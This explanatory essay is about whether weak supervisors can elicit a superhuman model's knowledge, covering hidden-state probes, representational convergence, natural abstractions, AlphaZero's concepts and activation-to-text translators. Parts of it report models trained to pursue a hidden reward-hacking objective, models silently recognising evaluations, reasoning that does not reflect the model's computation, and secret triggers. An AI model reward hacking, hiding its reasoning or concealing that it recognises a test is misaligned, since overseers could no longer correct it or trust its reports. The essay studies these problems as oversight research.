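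*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can switch between correct and incorrect several times within one attempt, as the model takes a wrong path and then backs out of it. A probe's reading halfway through may therefore be accurate at that point and still not match the correctness of the final answer.

One way to locate the decisive step is to restart the reasoning many times from different points. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes using the share of these continuations that end correctly. If two in ten succeed from just before a step and nine in ten from just after it, that step is decisive. A weak supervisor could calculate this share only on problems with known solutions, because the continuations must be checked against correct answers.

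### Can training turn a search into a single pass?

The line between stored and computed answers can move, because training can replace much of the computation otherwise needed to answer a question. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on positions from about 10 million chess games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible future moves, had scored the positions. The network learned to predict those scores in a single pass, without searching, and played fast online games at grandmaster level. It could judge positions it had never seen, so it had not just memorised the scores.

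Developers can do the same with language models by letting a model reason at length and then training it on the results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites several methods that train models to reason without writing out the steps.

What such training stores depends on how well the training generalizes. Training on "8,051 = 83 × 97" would put that fact in the weights, but it might not help the model factor 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Chess has patterns that carry over from one position to another, and factoring large numbers seems to have far fewer.

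Training a network to give answers that once required search should make weak supervision more useful, because a probe or label can then select something the network represents without searching. But the supervisor can no longer inspect the search that produced the answer. Stockfish can show the line of play that refutes a bad move, whereas a network trained on its evaluations gives only a score. The network would also tend to learn any systematic mistakes the search made.

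### How did a model trace the elliptic-curve seeds?

In October 2026, a model answered a cryptography question that people had been unable to answer for decades. Many digital signatures are based on elliptic curves. A US standard adopted in 2000 includes curves built from starting numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story until then was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

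Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model found in under 30 minutes that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked the result with his own program. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that for P-256, one of the curves, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd number it produced is the published seed.

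A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the generator produced 7,000 numbers from each second, it would give about 4 × 10¹¹ candidates. A seed of this length has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among the candidates is less than one in 10³⁶.

The model's weights probably contained much of what it needed, including how drand48 works and how programmers in the 1990s used it. They almost certainly did not contain the starting time, since nobody had written it down. Testing even a small fraction of the candidates takes far more computation than one pass through a network, so a probe applied to the question would have found no trace of the answer.

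Expert labels might have done harm here, as with the exponential time hypothesis, because most experts would probably have favoured the joke. Valsorda did not have to rely on experts or the model, because he could check whether his program reproduced the seeds. The program did not explain why the method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain.

### What does a supervisor have to elicit?

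When a model works out an answer, the supervisor has to get it to do enough work and then report the result honestly, and neither happens automatically. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and found that, by default, they did not reason as well as they could. Explicitly asking them to think step by step helped, although models do not need this prompt for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers also taught them to recall more.

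Most of the weak-to-strong evidence comes from models that did not reason before answering. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments classified answers without writing any reasoning, so the experiments tested what the models had stored or could compute in one pass. The same limit may help explain the poor result with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.7's success on the Ancient Greek exercise once it could reason first.

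Labeling final answers is a poor way to elicit effort from a model when the supervisor cannot check those answers. Suppose a model reports that it found no dangerous interactions between two drugs. The report could be the same whether the model searched thoroughly or guessed, so a supervisor who rates only the report rewards both equally. With a record of which databases the model searched, a supervisor who could not assess the drugs could still label whether the report matched the record.

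Honest reporting also seems to be a separate skill from knowing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict whether a mathematics problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would call it solvable. Both sets did much better than chance but relied on different directions in the activations. A model may therefore represent that a problem has no solution and still offer a solution.

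Sometimes the supervisor can check the result directly, for example by multiplying two factors or running a short program. In other cases the supervisor can check only the written steps, which helps only if they reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

A model's written reasoning follows its computation more closely on hard questions than on easy ones. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning and predicted the answer from that text alone. They measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. On the recall questions, the model often had its answer from the start but kept writing as though it were still deciding. The contrast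 was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

Some signs of doubt in the text were genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply. But they did not reliably coincide with the shift, so a reader could tell that the model had been uncertain but not which step changed its answer.

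The experiment with filler text shows that a model can do useful computation while writing meaningless words. Activations can also contain signs of error that the text lacks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the probe detected a signal at the first step, before any mistake had appeared in writing. However, the researchers could not use this signal to repair the reasoning. Copying activations from correct attempts into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

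*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a decisive part of the computation often happens in the activations before it appears in the text. It also cites models that reason in internal states without producing words, and these can outperform models that reason in writing on tasks that require exploring several paths. If developers widely adopt such models, supervisors will have fewer reasoning steps to read.

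Greater ability may also make a model's written steps less informative. These steps are most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve silently, and larger models work out more answers before they write anything. A superhuman model might need only one pass to answer a question that its supervisors would need pages of working to follow, and any explanation it wrote afterwards would not record how it found the answer.

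## Do models converge on concepts people can label?

People can only label things they have a concept for. If a superhuman model divides up the world roughly as people do, a label such as "safe" will match something inside it. Optimists can point to evidence that different models increasingly represent things in similar ways. The argument from this evidence has three steps:

1. Models with different designs and training data are becoming more alike.
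2. The likely reason is that they are all approaching the structure of the world itself.
3. A superhuman model will therefore have concepts that people can name.

The best-known version of the second step is the Platonic representation hypothesis. In a November 2026 forum post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt asserts that the hypothesis is right and on that basis recommends using weaker models to interpret larger ones.

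Even if models are approaching the structure of the world, people may not be able to label their concepts, because people haven't named all of that structure. In 1800, for example, chemists had no concept of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Models that had recovered the true structure of matter would have represented isotopes and agreed about them. But no chemist could have labelled an example, and labels for "the same substance" would have grouped different isotopes together.

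### How do researchers measure agreement between models?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and models gradually infer what casts them.

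Researchers cannot compare two models' activations number by number, because each model arranges its information differently. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each model represents as similar:

1. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia.
2. They ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and recorded the activations.
3. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. They did the same for its caption.
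4. They calculated what share of the ten neighbours the two lists had in common, and averaged this over all the pictures.

If the lists for a picture of a lighthouse have 2 neighbours out of 10 in common, the score for that picture is 0.2. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the formula for the average:

s = (1 / mk) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Here m is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours in each list, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two models' lists for item i. Identical lists give a score of 1, while random lists of ten from this collection would give about 0.01.

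Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models. However, the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, so on average the two shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real.

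Models may converge for three reasons. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does only a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also proved that some models would converge in an idealised world. These models learn by predicting which observations occur close together. The similarity they assign to two observations, a and b, approaches the following value, up to a constant:

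log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are how often each observation occurs, and P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, which is 4 times the chance rate, the ratio is 4 and the similarity is 2 bits. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on text would learn the same value if every event produces exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share a picture or a description.

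Real data do not meet this condition. For example, the caption "a red car" fits many different pictures. Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information cannot fully converge, and suggest that the information models share limits how closely they can agree. Likewise, if a superhuman model had information that people lacked, the hypothesis would give no reason to expect people to share the concepts the model built from it.

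### What did later tests find?

Later studies found less convergence than the original results suggested. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways unrelated models can appear similar. A wider model describes each item with more numbers, which makes accidental matches more likely under some measures. A deeper model has more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 chances for an accidental match.

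To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then found the score that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time, and counted only similarity above that threshold:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here s is the original score and τ is the threshold. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is about 0.14. Any score at or below the threshold becomes zero.

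The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models were therefore more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a September 2026 paper, cautions that the two measures differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

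The agreement about neighbours also depended on using a small collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car might be almost any vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both matches would be reasonable.

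With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop.

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions improved agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but longer ones added little.

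Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original setup. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models did not continue the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision models. The trend partly continued on tests of commonsense and text prediction. Convergence may therefore have levelled off, although the study did not test what happens when vision and language models become more capable together.

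These results matter for supervision because people often need to label fine distinctions. Whether a bridge is safe, for example, may depend on small differences between similar designs. A model could share the category "bridge" with its supervisors and still group individual bridges in ways they would not recognise.

Language models agree with one another much more closely. In Koepke and colleagues' tests on pictures with detailed captions, six language models from different families ordered the items within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A weak language model may therefore share many fine distinctions with a stronger one. People might share fewer of them, because they also learn through their senses, but the study did not test people.

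Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging towards (*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without recovering reality itself.

### Are human concepts natural?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect models to learn human concepts. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he suggests that most of the abstract concepts people use are "natural", meaning that they summarise the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. In a slide summary, he adds that many kinds of mind should converge on approximately the same concepts.

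A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and speed. Someone across the room can usually ignore almost all of this detail and predict what the gas will do from its temperature, pressure and volume. Any system that needs to predict the gas would benefit from the same summary, even if nobody taught it the word "temperature".

According to Wentworth's Telephone theorem, when information passes along a chain, each step can keep or lose information about the starting point but cannot add to it. Far along the chain, the only information left is what each step passes on almost perfectly. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, includes a formal proof.

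For example, suppose each person in a chain passes on a message containing two yes-or-no facts. Everyone repeats the first fact correctly, but each person has a 10% chance of reversing the second. After 20 people, the second fact is right with probability (1 + 0.8²⁰) / 2, or about 51%. This is barely better than guessing, so an observer at the end of the chain only needs a concept for the first fact.

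The theorem makes it plausible that the world favours some concepts over others, but it does not show that people use those concepts or that a neural network would learn them. To test both claims, Wentworth hopes to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the natural abstractions in an environment and record them in a standard form. Researchers could then compare them with the concepts people and models use.

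The hypothesis would be useful even if a superhuman model had many other concepts. If "diamond" is a natural concept, the model guarding the vault in the earlier thought experiment would probably represent the diamond in some form. People could then try to identify that concept in the model.

Even if most human concepts are natural, people may still lack most natural concepts. The concept of an isotope was as natural in 1800 as it is now, but nobody had it yet. Similarly, a model that understood a new drug could use a concept that summarised the drug's effects perfectly and that no doctor had ever needed.

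A more basic objection is that current models may agree because they learn from the same human data. That data reflects what people chose to photograph and write about, and models trained on it may also share some of its mistakes. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to build human-like systems and favour designs that suit the same computer chips. They think systems built for narrow tasks, such as predicting protein structure, might not converge.

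### Do models also make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of language models become more similar as the models become more capable. This suggests that models are not becoming alike only because they are getting closer to the truth, since one might then expect their remaining mistakes to have little in common.

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is:

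(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities they assign to each answer.

Shared training data could explain the trend, but so could the questions. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because capable models that answered correctly would all appear to make the same mistake.

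Whatever the cause, models that make similar mistakes are less useful for checking each other. In the example above, if the errors were independent, the checker would be wrong on 10 of every 100 questions that the other model got wrong. With a similarity of 0.5, it would be wrong on 55. A developer might take the models' agreement as confirmation, even though it partly reflected shared errors.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on about 8,700 answers each. A weak model might therefore prefer a strong model because the two make similar mistakes.

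This trend could also reduce the gains from weak-to-strong training, which were larger when the supervisor and student made different mistakes. A much weaker supervisor would still make many mistakes that the student did not, but their shared mistakes would be the hardest to notice.

### What did AlphaZero learn without human games?

A better test of natural concepts would use a system that had not learned from human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess and became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

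In 2022, a team led by Tom McGrath at DeepMind tested whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that human players use. They ran AlphaZero on positions from human games and trained linear probes on its activations to predict features such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king. They repeated this for different layers and stages of training. As AlphaZero learned to play, the probes became able to predict many of these concepts.

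Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero is stronger evidence for natural concepts than agreement between language models, because AlphaZero could not have copied the concepts from people. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules, in which losing pieces or exposing the king usually has the same consequences for every player. And the probes could find only concepts the researchers had thought to look for.

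Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. The study, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025, worked as follows:

1. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives, and looked for directions in its activations that separated them.
2. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker network to play better and it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.
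3. They collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.
4. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions.

All four grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

The result suggests that some unfamiliar concepts lack names only because nobody has encountered them yet. But four players is a very small sample, and practice with the positions may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also discarded concepts they could not teach to another network, so the study is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

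The grandmasters could not have labelled examples of the new concepts for weak supervision until they had learned those concepts from AlphaZero's moves. Developers could try to have a superhuman model teach people its concepts in the same way, but people would need some way to check that what it taught them was true. In chess, they can check against stronger programs and the results of games. Without such a check, a model that gave medical or political advice could teach its supervisors something persuasive but false.

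### Can a program translate activations into words?

Teaching each new concept through examples would take a long time. It would be easier if researchers could read concepts directly from a model.

Some evidence suggests that the parts of a large model are easier for people to understand than researchers once thought. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

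Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it weakens the claim that superhuman models will be full of concepts people cannot recognise. However, a researcher who recognises a neuron's concept after seeing many examples that activate it may not have been able to label it in advance. A model could also combine thousands of understandable neurons into a judgement nobody can easily follow.

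Another approach is to train a model to describe the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. A program records an activation as the original model reads some text.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation and writes a description of it.
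3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training changes both copies to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

No person has to label what the activation means. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

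If the distance in the denominator is 1 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20–40% of the variation.

A description can score well on reconstruction without being readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score improved. The researchers therefore first trained the copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model might be processing at that point in the text. This gave the verbaliser a readable style, which a penalty during later training helped to preserve. But training on these summaries also built Claude's assumptions about what matters into the method.

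### How do researchers check the translations?

To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also edited a description to see whether this would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the original model. The model then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some completions made little sense.

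The descriptions have already helped find a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred, well before answering, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

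In another test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from made-up documents that reward models scored recipes with chocolate higher. With access to the translations, the agent could identify this hidden objective even without the documents. The translations could therefore reveal something the model had learned but did not normally state.

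A verbaliser's descriptions can also be wrong. It might correctly report that a text was about Korean history but name a book the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that appeared in several nearby descriptions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

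Claims about what the model believes are harder to check because researchers cannot observe its beliefs directly. They tested such claims indirectly by making some evaluations more realistic, which should make a model less likely to recognise them as tests. The descriptions then mentioned testing no more often than before. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one sampled description that mentioned testing. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned testing in writing.

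By December 2026, Anthropic was relying more on these tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining how models work has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is tractable so far. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, people will depend more on tools that can read activations.

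### Would a fluent translation reveal a concept with no name?

A translator might be able to describe a concept that English has no word for by combining familiar words. For example, someone in 1800 could have described an isotope as "the same metal, but with slightly heavier atoms".

Concepts get harder to describe the further they are from what people know. The post by tsogt discusses a party game in which players can use only 33 words to describe a secret. Chocolate, salt and the sun are much easier to describe this way than a complicated financial product. English has far more words, but some relationships among thousands of instrument readings may still have no useful short description. Natural language autoencoders produce short descriptions, each less than about 500 tokens long.

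The training also barely rewards the verbaliser for describing an important concept that has only a small effect on the activation. Suppose the warning sign that a model uses to predict a power cut accounts for 0.1% of the variation. Leaving it out would reduce the FVE from 0.700 to 0.699, so the description could omit what engineers needed to know and still score almost as well.

The verbaliser might instead use the nearest familiar concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims generally harmed reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text than when they were unrelated, so a false claim can still help the reconstructor. In the power grid example, the verbaliser might write "routine changes in electricity demand", which would describe the general subject correctly but hide the danger.

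The test with the hidden motive does not rule this out. The verbaliser's training data contained none of the made-up documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them. People had also already described the idea of a bias in reward models in English. The test shows that a translation can reveal a concept the model was concealing, which is easier than revealing one that people have never described.

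Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model might respond to a secret trigger without being able to name it, while another method could detect the trigger in its activations. Researchers could infer from a poor reconstruction that the description had missed something, but they could not tell from the reconstruction score alone whether the missing part was noise, grammar or an unfamiliar concept.

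## Which observations would separate the two readings?

An observation separates the optimistic and pessimistic readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two. A result with a 90% chance under both readings leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. A result with a 60% chance under the optimistic reading and a 20% chance under the pessimistic one moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the optimistic reading, raising its probability from 50% to 75%.

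High PGR on familiar language tasks does little to separate the two readings. Optimists expect it because the student already knows the answers, and pessimists expect it because the student's pretraining text probably included similar questions. If the chance of high PGR is 90% on the optimistic reading and 80% on the pessimistic one, observing it raises the probability of the optimistic reading from 50% to only 53%. Low PGR, with corresponding chances of 10% and 20%, would have been more informative, lowering that probability from 50% to 33%.

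A more recent finding has the same weakness. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then compares this with the model's answer to one direct request for a probability. The single answer gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance in the best models, and much less in weak ones. This could mean that knowledge becomes easier to access as models improve, but pessimists could have predicted the same figure, because the method would miss any knowledge that never affects a model's responses.

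### What does each reading predict?

Six tests would give the readings a better chance to disagree:

| Test | Optimistic reading | Truth not salient | No matching human concept | Knowledge missing from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between supervisor and student widens | PGR stays level or rises | PGR falls, but a few correct labels restore it | PGR falls on fine distinctions and holds on broad ones | PGR falls on tasks that no text covers |
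| Pretraining omits the answers but keeps the evidence | PGR is almost as high as with the answers | PGR is low, but a few correct labels restore it | PGR is low where the model groups cases differently from people | PGR is no higher than without the evidence |
| The student gains a skill only through reinforcement learning | PGR is the same as for a skill learned from text | PGR is lower, but a few correct labels restore it | PGR is low for the parts of the skill people cannot describe | PGR is low for the whole skill |
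| The student practises predicting its supervisor | PGR barely changes | PGR falls towards 0 | PGR falls towards 0 for concepts people cannot name | PGR is near 0 even without the practice |
| A network learns concepts by self-play | Weak labels find unfamiliar concepts as well as familiar ones | Weak labels find only the most prominent concepts | Weak labels find only the familiar concepts | No clear prediction, because the network has read no text |
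| The answers arrive later | The student beats its supervisors and its untuned self | The student beats them only after training on a few correct answers | The student beats them only on outcomes people can describe | The student does no better than its supervisors' combined opinion |

Every test needs an extra run in which the student trains on a few correct labels. If a few are enough, the student already had the knowledge and the weak labels failed to elicit it. If it needs thousands, it probably lacked the knowledge. *Bits That Count* reports that teaching a skill takes far more information than eliciting one.

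The comparison has to use models of the same size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same training either improved the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions slightly or made them worse.

### Does recovery hold as the gap widens?

Researchers could pretrain models of many sizes on the same text, have the smallest one label examples for several tasks, and train all the others on those labels. Some tasks should require only broad categories and others fine distinctions. Before training the largest student, the researchers would predict its PGR from the smaller ones. A PGR at or above the prediction on every task would favour the optimistic reading, and one well below it would favour the pessimistic reading.

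The original weak-to-strong experiments give no clear answer, because PGR rose with the student's size on language tasks and fell on chess. The number of labels can also change the result. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes students trained on the outputs of smaller teachers, using 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. The students outperformed their teachers only when the data were limited. With enough data, their error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Those datasets contain far more information than a few thousand yes-or-no labels, so the finding shows that imitation eventually brings a student to its teacher's level, but not how many labels that would take in a weak-to-strong test. A gap experiment should therefore repeat each run with more labels.

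The first weak-to-strong researchers also suggested having third graders supervise the strongest models. Adults could supply the correct answers for checking the results, and the supervisors' errors would be human. A child's mistakes may differ from an expert's, but the human text used to pretrain a model probably contains plenty of both.

### Can weak labels elicit an answer the model never read?

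To test for pretraining leakage, researchers could remove a set of conclusions from the pretraining text while keeping the evidence for them. Drug side effects would suit this, because doctors publish individual case reports as well as general findings:

1. Pretrain one model on all the text, a second on text without the general findings, and a third on text without the findings or the case reports.
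2. Have a small medical model label statements about side effects, with about 70% accuracy.
3. Train all three models on these labels, and train copies of them on correct labels.
4. Compare their accuracy on new statements.

If the model pretrained only on case reports recovers nearly as much of the performance gap as the model pretrained on everything, weak labels can elicit a conclusion that was not in its pretraining data. If it does no better than the model pretrained on neither, the high PGR in earlier experiments probably depended on leakage. Any gain in the model pretrained on neither must come from averaging out the supervisor's errors or from other parts of its pretraining.

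The researchers should also try removing different amounts of evidence, because the effect may be abrupt. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a student whose starting direction had a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth never beat its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or higher soon did, but with long training their errors rose back towards the supervisor's level.

Researchers can already remove a subject from pretraining, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did worse on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The models might only have had less practice with multiple-choice questions, so the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on such questions, with biology research removed. They concluded that the filtered model was most likely ignorant of the subject.

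Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering individual tokens became more effective with scale and, with enough pretraining, still worked when some tokens were misclassified. All this research was done to stop people from teaching dangerous knowledge back to a model. It shows that the first step of the side-effects experiment is feasible, but it doesn't show what weak labels would elicit afterwards.

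### What can models with early cut-off dates show?

A model trained only on old text has no training data on later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For a direct comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

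In one test, models of both kinds saw a few Python functions and then had 100 tries at writing new ones. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model turned a cipher's encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The examples were correct, so the test measured how well the models learned something new from good demonstrations, and models this small would probably struggle with that whichever reading is right.

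Levine and colleagues' model could serve as the student in a weak-to-strong experiment. A small modern model would label two kinds of statement with 70% accuracy: scientific findings from after 1930 that followed from earlier evidence, and arbitrary later facts, such as who won an election. If the optimistic reading is right, the student will be more accurate than its labels on the findings but not on the arbitrary facts. If it is more accurate on both, later text has probably leaked into its training data.

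Such leaks have already happened. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier version could give details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to measure them, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak. However, a modern model selected the events and scored the answers, so the test favours famous events and could miss leaks about obscure ones.

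*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a current model to behave as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, though it would take fewer resources. The risk is greatest when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question, as it often would be in questions about discoveries.

### Can weak labels reach a skill learned from rewards?

For this experiment, researchers would invent a new puzzle and choose a model that failed to solve it in 10,000 tries, which makes its chance of success per try very likely lower than 0.03%. One copy of the model would learn the puzzle by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its solutions. Another would learn from written explanations until both copies solved the same share of new puzzles.

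A weak supervisor would then label something that neither copy had been trained to state, such as whether a given position can still be solved. Both copies and the original model would train on these labels, with the original model's result showing how much can be learned from the labels alone. Equal PGR in the two copies would support the optimistic reading. A much lower PGR in the copy that learned from rewards would support the pessimists' view that the way a model gains its knowledge matters.

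Counting early failures is essential because rewards may only improve a skill the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, so the type of training alone doesn't show whether a skill is new.

The closest existing study used weak rewards during reinforcement learning instead of weak labels after it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Typical pretraining text covers mathematics heavily, science moderately and graph puzzles very little. The researchers replaced the correct answers to a chosen share of the training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers.

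When up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, most models did about as well as with correct answers. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Qwen got worse on graph puzzles once half the answers were wrong, and so did Llama on mathematics and science. Llama also earned almost the same training reward in mathematics whether the answers were right or wrong, which suggests it was memorising them.

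The researchers then tested whether more preparation would help Llama. They continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and trained it on worked reasoning for up to 43,500 problems. This version learned well even with 70% of the answers wrong. Training on worked reasoning without the extra pretraining gave no meaningful improvement at that error rate.

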